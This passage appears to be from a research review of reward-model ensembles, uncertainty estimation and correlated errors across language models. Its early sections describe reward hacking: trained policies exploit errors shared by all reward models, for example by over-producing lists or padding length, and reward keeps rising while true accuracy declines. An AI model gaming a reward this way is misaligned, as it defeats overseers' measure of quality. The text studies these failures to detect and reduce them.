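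Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores made little difference compared with plain averaging, so most of the benefit came from more accurate scores, not from using disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues may have gotten different results because their labels were noisy and their search was much heavier.

Even the ensembles whose members had different pre-training rewarded some of the same flaws. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of an assistant's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

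### Recent tests of reward ensembles

Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small language model to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward averaged over four evaluators, which were the model itself and three frozen models from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Averaging clearly failed here, but the experiment did not test a penalty for disagreement, and including the model among its own judges may have made exploitation easier.

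Averaging still has a theoretical basis. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the loss from optimising a flawed reward by that reward's distance from the true one, and derives how quickly the benefit of averaging over training runs appears. But averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares, such as a tendency to overrate lists.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such an error. They also bound how far search can inflate the winning score. If errors are normal and the average score has error variance $v$, the expected inflation for the best of $K$ answers is at most

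$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

apart from a constant that affects every answer to the prompt equally. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.16 and the individual error one of 0.04. With 12,500 answers, the bound is 1.94 for one judge, 1.78 for five and 1.74 for any number, however large. In this simple setting, the average error is also independent of the disagreement. Choosing the highest average score therefore selects for shared error without making the judges disagree more.

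An outside measure of quality could reveal the shared error, but it usually has errors too. If a researcher treats one stronger judge as the truth, that judge's random errors look like errors that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two outside measures with independent errors, which works for the same reason as multiplying the residuals from two labels.

There is modest evidence that disagreement among reward models tracks their error. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that, on synthetic data with known noise, disagreement predicted error moderately well, and better in larger ensembles. But using disagreement to choose which human comparisons to collect brought no significant improvement.

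*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four newer designs that need less compute: an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters (small trainable additions to the language model), Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer. No design was consistently best. The starting network and its size mattered most, and designs that kept it frozen did much better if it had already been trained on a large set of preferences. This earlier training improves the scores, but it also gives every ensemble member the same starting point, which Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest hides errors.

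*RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 0.01 for its intervals, but its measure penalises an interval only when it fails to contain the observed frequency, so very wide intervals would get a perfect score. The paper discourages such intervals with a separate score that rewards confident correct predictions. It did not test the designs in reinforcement learning, so its results don't show which would best resist overoptimisation.

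### Reward models with a variance output

Reward models can also be mean-variance networks. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained one on ratings of several of an answer's attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and the reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. They interpreted the variance as aleatoric uncertainty in human preferences. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of three such models and took the largest difference between their rewards.

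They tried two losses. One is the Gaussian likelihood. The other compares a random draw from the predicted distribution with the rating, like the loss in Li and colleagues' released robot code, so the best variance is zero however much people disagree. The table gives scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, for models built on two different starting networks:

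| Scoring layer | Skywork start | Fsfairx start |
|---|---|---|
| No variance output | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Variance output, sampled loss | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Variance output, likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The sampled loss, which cannot learn the noise, gave the best results, while training with the likelihood loss did slightly worse than training without a variance output. Lou and colleagues attribute the gain to modelling preferences as distributions, but regularisation from the random draws during training is a more plausible explanation. Training made only one pass through the data, so the variances may have kept some information from initialisation or from the path of training, but nothing in the sampled loss would make them match human disagreement.

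Lou and colleagues also report that rewards with low uncertainty were more reliable, and that discarding uncertain ones improved the language models they trained. As in the refusal tests on brain scans, filtering can work even if the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed up. But it could also remove training examples on questions where people have different but stable preferences.

Distributional preference learning, an approach by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) that *RewardUQ* lists among the mean-variance methods, likewise gives each answer a distribution of scores. When the data are comparisons, such a variance has no absolute size. If the scores of two answers are independent and normal, the chance that A beats B is

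$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 with a combined variance of 1 gives 84%, and so does a lead of 2 with a combined variance of 4. Comparisons with other answers can show which answers have relatively large variances. But multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant never changes a prediction.

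The cause of the variance is just as hard to determine. A reward model might predict 50% for a group of answer pairs for any of these reasons:

- Everyone is indifferent between the answers and chooses at random.
- Half the annotators prefer A by 2 points and half prefer B by 2 points, so A wins 88% of the time with one group and 12% with the other.
- Everyone would agree on each pair, but the model cannot tell the pairs where A is better from those where B is.

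With one label per pair, all three cases look the same. As with the X-rays, a second person's label can identify the third case, but it cannot separate indifferent annotators from divided ones, because labels from two random people match half the time in both cases. Separating them would require asking the same person again after they had forgotten their first answer. Divided annotators would then repeat their choice about 79% of the time, and indifferent ones 50%. Labels from two people can therefore separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty here, but they cannot show whether the aleatoric part comes from a lack of preference or from disagreement between people.

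### How often language models make the same mistake

Combining different language models should help more than combining copies of one, provided that the different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

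Comparing agreement with random choice is a weak test, because models with little else in common can choose the same plausible wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using the other models in their sample of 38 to estimate how likely models in general were to choose each wrong answer. They measured how different two models' writing was by how little compressing their texts together helped, after adjusting for character frequencies. Across ten benchmarks, excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Differences in meaning between the texts did not show this pattern. The correction removes agreement on wrong answers that models in general tend to choose, so these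 low values do not mean that models rarely fail together. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves an ensemble.

Language models that judge other models' answers can make similar errors even when they come from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google's Gemini family. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an openly released one. Panels that combined the two kinds did not always vote more accurately, because the openly released judges were weaker.

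Correlation limits how much an ensemble can gain from more members. If $J$ models have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty models are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.69. Errors in the answer key explained little of this.

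*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure does not measure shared epistemic error alone, because a forecast's error is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, which includes the randomness of the event itself. Three perfect forecasters would make identical errors, a correlation of 1, even if they shared no misconceptions. The models are probably still unusually alike, since the paper gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, whose errors contain the same kind of randomness.

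An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on about 3% of the questions in each set, far more than a standard statistical model with those correlations predicted. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 such questions in one set and 6 in the other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

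### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as if they were members of a population. Comparing the models' answers with real survey responses makes it possible to measure the error the models share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) did this with six models from four families, using 60 questions on global opinion and 12 countries. Each model repeatedly answered as a random person from a given country. Zerhoudi compared the models' average with real responses for both the share of people choosing an option in one country (a level) and the difference between two countries' shares (a contrast).

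An estimate counted as invalid if it was more than 10 percentage points off after allowing for sampling error. Disagreement among the six models identified invalid contrasts better than invalid levels. When an invalid estimate was paired with a valid one, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87% of the time for contrasts and 71% of the time for levels. Guessing would give 50%.

To explain the difference, Zerhoudi split the error of model $s$ in country $c$, for a given question and option, into three parts:

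$$e_{s,c} = a + p_c + m_{s,c}.$$

| Part of the error | Share of the variance | Visible as disagreement? | In a contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$: same for all models and countries | 38% | No | Cancels |
| $p_c$: same for all models, varies by country | 21% | No | Remains |
| $m_{s,c}$: specific to one model | 42% | Yes | Remains |

The models therefore shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another approve of a policy, and all the models overstate approval by 15 points in both. Their levels of 75% and 55% are wrong, but the difference of 20 points is right. In general,

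$$e_{s,A}-e_{s,B} = (p_A-p_B)+(m_{s,A}-m_{s,B}),$$

so $a$ drops out whatever its size. The same cancellation occurs when a reward model compares two answers to one prompt. An error that raises both scores equally is harmless, while a shared liking for lists affects only the answer that contains one.

Contrasts still contain shared error, and subtraction can even increase it. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are unrelated, their difference has twice the variance of either one. On the table's scale, the error variance of the six-model average then falls from 58 for a level to 42 for a contrast, so the typical error should fall by about 15%. The measured mean absolute error fell by 17%, from 0.199 to 0.166, but most contrasts with a clear verdict were still invalid.

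Zerhoudi tested the explanation by estimating $a$ for each question and option from seven countries and subtracting it from the models' levels in the other five. The mean absolute error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246, so arbitrary adjustments do not explain the gain. The correction helped most on the questions where the first seven countries had suggested a large constant error. Because it shifts all six models equally, it leaves their disagreement unchanged, so the result is direct evidence, on real data, of a large error that cannot be detected from their disagreement.

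It is less clear why disagreement identifies invalid contrasts so well. The model-specific parts of the error average to zero across the six models by definition, so the error of the models' average is entirely shared. Disagreement can predict that error only if the models disagree more where their shared error is larger. Part of the success may come from easy cases, such as options that almost nobody chooses, where both the error and the disagreement are small. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the models chose most often for each question, the 87% for contrasts fell to 61%, and the 71% for levels fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing. Random variation in the models' repeated answers, pooled over all six models, predicted invalid contrasts as well as disagreement did.

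Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement to human respondents. Among the remaining contrasts with a clear verdict, the invalid share fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. About half of the remaining contrasts had no clear verdict. The bias correction reduced error far more, but it requires human answers to the same question from other countries, so it cannot help with new questions.
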